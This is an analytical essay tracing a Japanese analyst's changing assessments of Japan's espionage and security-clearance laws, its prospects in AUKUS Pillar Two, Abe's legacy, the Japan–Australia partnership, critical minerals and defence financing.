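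The anti-espionage law has also been delayed. In June, RUSI's commentary still gave later in 2026 as the expected date. *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026) reports that by November the government was aiming for the following spring at the earliest. The clearest part of the plan is a register for people and organisations that gather information or try to exert influence on behalf of foreign governments. Employees of consultancies, think tanks and advertising agencies might have to register before they contact officials, spread information that could affect an election or hand out money. The government would punish those who fail to register, falsify their identity or make threats. The register resembles the Australian one that Hanada praised in 2023, but it does not settle what sentence a spy would face or which acts would count as espionage.

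Takaichi's party has no majority in the upper house and needed opposition votes for the intelligence law. Its two-thirds majority in the lower house would let it override the upper house on the espionage bill, but doing so would hurt it somewhat politically. Critics fear wider surveillance of citizens and weak democratic oversight. According to RUSI's commentary, "some version" of the bill is likely to pass, but a compromise could drop some of the offences Hanada wants.

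### How far the reversal holds

When Hanada published his reversal, the frigate selection was the only major item on his list that had already happened. The rest were plans, proposals and recommendations. Nine months later Japan has the intelligence bureau and looser export rules, so he was right to take Takaichi's promises seriously. But the bureau was not on his earlier list, and the export rules had proved less of an obstacle than he thought. Japan still does not meet the standard he set in 2023, because the two legal problems at the centre of that year's article, penalties and coverage, remain.

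By 2026 Hanada was asking whether Japan had a government able and willing to pass the necessary laws, not just whether it had those laws, as he had in 2023. In both articles he says that Japan is not ready. His forecast changed, but "almost the opposite" exaggerates the change.

The 2023 article may also have been too harsh. It judges Japan mostly by its criminal law, but partners who share secrets also depend on vetting and careful handling. Japan's worst known failure to protect such secrets came to light in 2006–2007, after a junior naval officer copied details of the American Aegis air-defence system onto a disc and passed it to other officers. The United States temporarily stopped shipping parts for Aegis upgrades. In 2007 the two governments agreed to give each other's military secrets "substantially equivalent" protection, which did not oblige Japan to copy American law.

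Japan then tightened its procedures. The secrets act legally required background checks, and from December 2014 defence contractors needed the ministry's consent for each employee who handled classified information. Japanese companies have since carried out final assembly of the F-35 fighter, whose technology the United States guards closely, without any reported leak of classified information. If Washington can trust Japan with that aircraft when its maximum sentence for leaks is ten years, life imprisonment is probably not a precondition for every Pillar Two project. But the F-35 arrangement rests on Japan's long alliance with the United States, and Britain and Australia may not accept all the practices that developed within it.

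Many of the remaining weaknesses in Japan's information security would persist even with heavier criminal sentences. Each ministry vets its own staff for access to designated secrets, with no single national system, and cabinet ministers need no clearance. In 2020 a cyberattack on Mitsubishi Electric reportedly exposed information about a hypersonic glide vehicle, and hypersonics is one of the fields Pillar Two covers. A law passed in 2025 lets the authorities monitor suspicious internet traffic and disable the source of a cyberattack.

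### The 2024 security clearance law

Hanada's March 2026 article does not mention a law that bears directly on Pillar Two. The law, passed in 2024 under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, created a new category of classified information for economic security, including dual-use technology, with its own clearance system. Older arrangements had developed around the armed forces and a small group of traditional contractors. The new law extends vetting to other companies, and the government hoped it would help them join international projects. Pillar Two needs newcomers such as makers of drones, AI or space systems. The law also gives the Cabinet Office a central role in background checks, which for this category avoids the problem of each ministry vetting its own people.

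The law achieves little by Hanada's criteria. It protects information only at the "confidential" level, below secret and top secret, and its maximum prison sentence is five years, half that of the secrets act. It does not create a general crime of spying for a foreign state. A university laboratory could benefit if its researchers obtained clearances for a classified project, but most academic work would remain outside the system.

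The law still shows that part of the structure was in place before Takaichi took office. Hanada calls the reforms under Kishida and his successor, Shigeru Ishiba, incremental and treats Takaichi's as different in kind. In May 2024, George Mulgan had already counted reform of the clearance system in Japan's favour. A fuller version of Hanada's argument would give less weight to one election and more to a decade of gradual change, which a new prime minister is less likely to undo.

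### Consultation without membership

The three AUKUS governments must also want Japan to join. *The JAUKUS Option Revisited* (Akimoto, 2026) describes a cautious start. Consultations with Japan focused first on whether its autonomous maritime systems could work with those of the three members, and Japan observed a Pillar Two naval exercise in October 2024. In April 2024, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said there were no plans to add a fourth member. Japan had not joined when Akimoto wrote in February 2026.

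Japan also had doubts. Perth USAsia Centre's *Japan's views on AUKUS* (2023) found that Japan was not yet convinced the partnership offered enough, and that institutional barriers were still a major obstacle.

Akimoto also reviews the debate among analysts. Rena Sasaki wanted to speed up discussions on Japan's entry and argued that membership would internationalise and revive its defence industry. This is a good reason for Japan to apply, but not a reason for the current members to accept the risk of leaks. Michito Tsuruoka, a professor at Keio University, took a position close to Hanada's first one, arguing that Japan's standards for protecting information did not match those of the members, and that Japan and the members could not build the necessary trust "overnight".

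Sasaki's case is stronger for single projects than for full membership of Pillar Two. Japan is already working with Australia on undersea communication and with the United States on uncrewed aircraft, and each project needs only enough security to protect its own secrets. A record of handling those secrets safely would also give AUKUS members better evidence to judge Japan by than a new statute. The barriers Hanada describes matter more for full membership, where Japan would expect regular access to technology that the three countries now share only among themselves.

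## Japan's alliance, trade and supply chains from Abe to Takaichi

Takaichi inherited much of her security policy from Shinzo Abe, who governed Japan in 2006–07 and again from 2012 to 2020. Hanada has written about Abe since 2017, describing him as holding on to the American alliance whoever was president while making his own arrangements in trade. He expects roughly the same of Takaichi.

### Why Abe survived his setbacks

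In July 2017 Abe's Liberal Democratic Party fell from 59 seats to 23 in the 127-seat Tokyo assembly, and his government's approval rating dropped to around 30 per cent. In *Abe’s Troubles at Home Are Cause for Concern Abroad* (2017), Hanada still predicted little change in defence policy. North Korean missiles and Chinese coast guard patrols left Japan no room to cut back, he thought, and the opposition had nothing to put in place of Abe's policy. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, had once backed moving the US marines on Okinawa out of Japan, but it had not explained how Japan would fill the gap. (The author note also says that Hanada had been a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University since 2015, a start date that his other biographies leave out.)

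Hanada did expect Abe to miss his target of adding a paragraph on the armed forces to Article 9, the war-renouncing clause of the constitution, by 2020. In a Kyodo poll, 54.8 per cent of respondents opposed amendment under Abe and 32.6 per cent supported it. Abe left office without amending the constitution.

A year later, in *Sources of Shinzo Abe's resilience*, Hanada pointed out that lower tensions abroad could hurt Abe politically. Relations with China had improved since late 2017, and Trump had met Kim Jong-un in June 2018. Voters who felt safer would be harder to persuade that Japan needed stronger forces.

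That article already outlines Hanada's later view. The alliance was the cornerstone of Abe's policy "regardless of who is US President", but Abe was also trying to loosen the constitutional limits on self-defence because the United States might become less willing to engage in North-East Asia. He had also gone ahead on trade without the United States, concluding a Pacific pact after Trump withdrew from it, signing an agreement with the European Union and staying in talks on a third agreement that included China.

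### Pressure from abroad, decisions at home

Hanada put this explanation in theoretical terms in *Realist Japan?*, his 2022 master's thesis. Structural realists would attribute Abe's changes to a shifting balance of power, and constructivists to changes in Japan's identity and norms. Hanada argues that neither explanation is enough alone. He prefers neoclassical realism, in which international pressure pushes a state in a certain direction and domestic politics shapes its response.

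He tests the theory on three cases: Abe's security reforms and handling of the American alliance, his management of relations with China, and his promotion of the Free and Open Indo-Pacific. Drawing mainly on Japanese-language sources, he finds that China's rise was the main cause of the shift. Two domestic factors shaped the policies Japan adopted in response: "leader images" (the beliefs through which leaders interpret the world) and how the government made decisions. These factors sometimes made policy more practical than strict realism would predict. The thaw with Beijing that he described in 2018 looks like an example.

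A theory that allows for both foreign pressure and domestic politics can fit almost any outcome, so testing it requires a case in which one changed and the other did not. Abe's departure is such a case. Fumio Kishida came from a different faction of the party, yet at the end of 2022 his government rewrote Japan's security strategy and expanded its defence effort. *The Two Logics Driving Japan’s Security Policy* (Sahashi, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen officials and politicians about that decision. Many denied that Washington had pressed them directly. Sahashi thinks this was true in a narrow sense, but that Tokyo had felt a general "political heat" from Washington to spend more.

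The policy outlived Abe, so his personal beliefs cannot explain all of it. Hanada's other domestic factor, centralised policymaking, better explains why it lasted. In *Abe’s drive to “bring back Japan”*, written days after a gunman killed Abe in July 2022, Hanada noted that Abe had centralised policymaking in the prime minister's office, where later prime ministers could use the same system.

In the essay, Hanada credits Abe with reviving the Pacific trade pact and with the law that allowed Japan, within limits, to help defend other countries. He also lists Abe's failures. Critics attacked Abe's efforts to win over Russia, he was not receptive to Seoul, and his visit to the Yasukuni Shrine, which many neighbours associate with Japanese militarism, made his claim to defend a rules-based order less clear. Hanada asks how far Abe's friendship with Trump restrained China or softened Trump's scepticism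 about alliances, but does not answer.

Hanada's best evidence for Abe's lasting influence is that the largest opposition party had adopted a good part of Abe's policy by 2022. It wanted a conference on a free and open Indo-Pacific and supported a bigger defence budget. In 2017 Hanada had attributed the policy's survival to the lack of an alternative.

### Two readings of Australia and Japan

Takaichi visited Canberra in May 2026, during a war that the United States and Israel had started against Iran. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted energy supplies, and Washington had moved forces, including a marine unit based in Japan, from Asia to the Middle East. Hanada and Lockyer used the visit to set out two ways of understanding the partnership.

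On the middle-power reading, Australia and Japan are building up their own defences, economies and political systems to resist domination by either the United States or China. They form the core of a loose coalition that could also include South-East Asia, India, New Zealand and the Pacific islands. On the US-centred reading, the two countries are trying to preserve the postwar order by strengthening their alliances and keeping Washington engaged, and the main danger comes from authoritarian states, above all China. Hanada and Lockyer think both readings can be true, and that the balance between them depends on the policy area.

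They find the middle-power reading convincing on trade. Trump put tariffs on both Japan and Australia. After he withdrew the United States from the Pacific trade pact in his first term, the two countries led the negotiations that preserved it as the CPTPP, which covers 14 per cent of the world economy. Both also ratified the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a larger agreement that includes China but not the United States.

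The CPTPP is the better evidence because it shows that the two governments could lead a group of states after Washington had left. RCEP shows that they will sign an agreement without American approval, but a pact that makes trade with China easier does little to protect them from Chinese pressure. *Japan Engaging Like-Minded Countries to Sidestep China- and Trump-Related Risks* gives a newer example. In April 2026 Takaichi announced $10 billion in financing for Asian partners short of energy because of the Hormuz crisis, which resulted from a war begun by Japan's own ally, the United States.

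On defence, however, Hanada and Lockyer write that Japan "has no appetite for a middle-power approach", because China, North Korea and Russia are close by. Takaichi, like Abe, treats the United States as an anchor to keep in place. Australia is further from the danger, and many Australians regard Taiwan as someone else's problem. Some analysts therefore worry that a more hawkish Japan could draw Australia into a war. Hanada and Lockyer reply that Australia's intelligence-sharing, its part in AUKUS and the American forces that rotate through its territory would shape its choices over Taiwan, whatever its government says in public.

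The two governments also differ about Washington. According to a Lowy Institute commentary based on conversations in Tokyo, the Japanese tend to see America's current behaviour as a passing phase, while Australians see a lasting change in its character. If so, Japan has more reason than Australia to wait for the alliance to return to what it was.

Hanada and Lockyer conclude that neither country can opt out of its alliance, so each should make itself indispensable to Washington. Being indispensable gives Washington a reason to defend Japan, but their own example shows that it may not stop an American president from putting another region first. Few allies in Asia are more useful to the United States than Japan, yet Washington sent the marine unit Japan hosts to the Middle East.

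### Is Australia a hedge?

Two days after the article appeared, the press quoted Hanada as saying that Takaichi's visit aimed to establish "a common direction for maintaining a free and open order" in the face of Chinese aggression, according to Macquarie University's record of the comment. The reporter then paraphrased him as saying that close ties with Canberra gave Tokyo a hedge against overdependence on either Washington or Beijing. This seems to contradict the article, in which he and Lockyer wrote that Takaichi does not see the United States as a partner to hedge against.

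The two statements probably differ because they concern different subjects. Hanada and Lockyer were writing about defence. The South China Morning Post article that carried Hanada's comment is mostly about supply chains, energy and a new declaration on economic security, in which the two governments promised to coordinate their responses to economic coercion. Analysts told the newspaper that this promise was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. The word "hedge" is also known only from the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of his view.

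Other analysts do apply the word to defence. The Strategist's *Security integration without reassurance* (2025) puts more weight on independence from Washington than Hanada does. It argues that American, Japanese and Australian forces are working together more closely than ever, but that Tokyo and Canberra have lost confidence that an American president would use them. In November 2025 Takaichi publicly linked Taiwan's security to Japan's, and Beijing reacted unusually strongly. Tokyo expected firm American backing, but senior officials in Washington said little. The article predicts that Japan and Australia will stay in their alliances while investing in their own forces and in each other, in case the United States does not come to their aid.

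The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* (2026) calls the two countries' approach "stewarding", in which allies support the American-led order without waiting for Washington to lead. It rejects the view that they are hedging, because a state hedges when it keeps its alignment ambiguous, and neither country does. Both are buying American weapons and improving bases for American troops. When Japan, Britain and Italy agreed to build a fighter together, they stressed from the outset that it would work with US forces.

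Much of this disagreement is about wording. Japan remains close to the United States while building capabilities it could fall back on, and the same frigate or missile can strengthen the alliance or reduce Japan's reliance on it. Sahashi's view is closest to Hanada's. Sahashi says Japan's investments in satellites, intelligence and long-range missiles are meant to make the alliance more reliable, upgrading "Plan A to Plan A-plus". Sahashi adds that Japan would have to take another path if the alliance no longer seemed able to help defend Japanese territory. Hanada and Lockyer, who treat the alliance as "foundational – not optional", do not discuss that possibility.

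One policy can fit both readings, as in the Pacific islands. On 24 February 2026 Hanada published "Why Japan must help counter China's presence in the Pacific" in *The Diplomat*, according to his Macquarie University profile. The next day he gave a talk on the islands as a "new strategic frontier" for US-Japan cooperation. In May he and Lockyer listed the island states among possible members of a middle-power coalition. Countering China there would be a change for Tokyo. CSIS's *Japan's Pacific Moment* describes Japan as having mostly offered the islands development aid and cautious diplomacy.

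### Critical minerals: trade or defence?

Hanada and Lockyer do not apply their division to a policy that involves both trade and defence. Critical minerals such as rare earths would be a good test because they go into both civilian goods and weapons. Japan still buys about 60 to 70 per cent of its rare earths from China, and almost all of the heavier ones, according to a 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

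Early in 2026 Beijing banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. During Takaichi's visit in May, Australia committed up to A$1.3 billion (about US$936 million) to critical minerals projects with Japanese involvement, which could supply Japan with nickel, graphite and rare earths.

The deal fits the middle-power reading in that two governments made it with public money and did not need Washington to arrange it. But its purpose fits the US-centred reading, since it reduces China's hold over an American ally and helps to supply that ally's arms industry, aims that Washington shares. A Lowy Institute article describes a Japanese rare earth project in the Brazilian state of Goiás, where the US government announced in February 2026 that it would invest more than $500 million.

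In this case, then, who is applying the pressure matters more than whether the issue is trade or defence. Japan and Australia have reason to act as middle powers when the United States imposes tariffs. When China withholds minerals, their interests mostly coincide with America's, and they can act without the United States and not be acting against it. A shortage in which American and Japanese arms makers both wanted the same Australian ore would be harder, because Australia would have to choose between its ally and its closest partner in the region.

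The same dependence complicates a proposal by Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi. Defence Connect's *Japan turns to dual-use technology to power a new defence industrial strategy* reports that he said in late February that Tokyo should consider a "China-free" supply chain for defence equipment. Macquarie's profile records that Hanada spoke to the press on 6 March about whether this was feasible, but not what he said.

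Ore has to be separated and refined before a factory can use it, so buying from a mine in Australia or Brazil would still leave Japan exposed to the same ban if the mine sends its output to China for processing. In the Lowy Institute article, the real measure of success is therefore processing plants outside China. Stockpiles can cover a short interruption, as RSIS notes, which gives Japan some time to build these plants.

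### Paying for defence

Hanada's views on how Japan should pay for its larger forces are known only from remarks to the press in January 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that the cabinet had just approved a defence budget of 7.95 trillion yen, up 16.5 per cent, and agreed to sell Japanese-made Patriot missiles to the United States.

Hanada said that the best and only way to secure the budget in the long term was to revive Japan's defence industry and tax its profits. According to Macquarie University's record of the interview, he called the Patriot sale "a good starting point". Until the industry grew, he said, the government would have to raise corporate and personal taxes and cut social welfare, which took up 33.6 per cent of spending. He also suggested using surpluses, such as about 1 trillion yen from the account Japan uses to intervene in currency markets.

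A rough calculation, which is not Hanada's, shows how much the arms industry would have to sell for the long-term plan to work. Suppose arms companies earn a 10 per cent profit and pay 30 per cent of it in tax. The state then collects 3 yen on every 100 yen of sales. To cover the 2024 increase alone, about 1.1 trillion yen, the industry would need sales of roughly 38 trillion yen, almost five times the defence budget. Income tax from its workers and suppliers would help, but most of the money would still have to come from other taxpayers or spending cuts.

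A stronger defence industry could also save Japan money through exports, which spread the cost of designing a missile over more units. In 2024 Hanada thought the export rules were still too restrictive for this, and the cabinet has since loosened them. A China-free supply chain would probably raise costs, at least at first, because new sources of parts and refined minerals would be more expensive than the Chinese ones.

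The short-term measures he proposed are also the hardest politically. In 2018 he observed that more than a quarter of Japan's people were over 65 and that welfare spending was becoming harder to reform. In 2024 he asked the government to cut welfare spending to pay for defence, which he said would take "the determination to make controversial political decisions".
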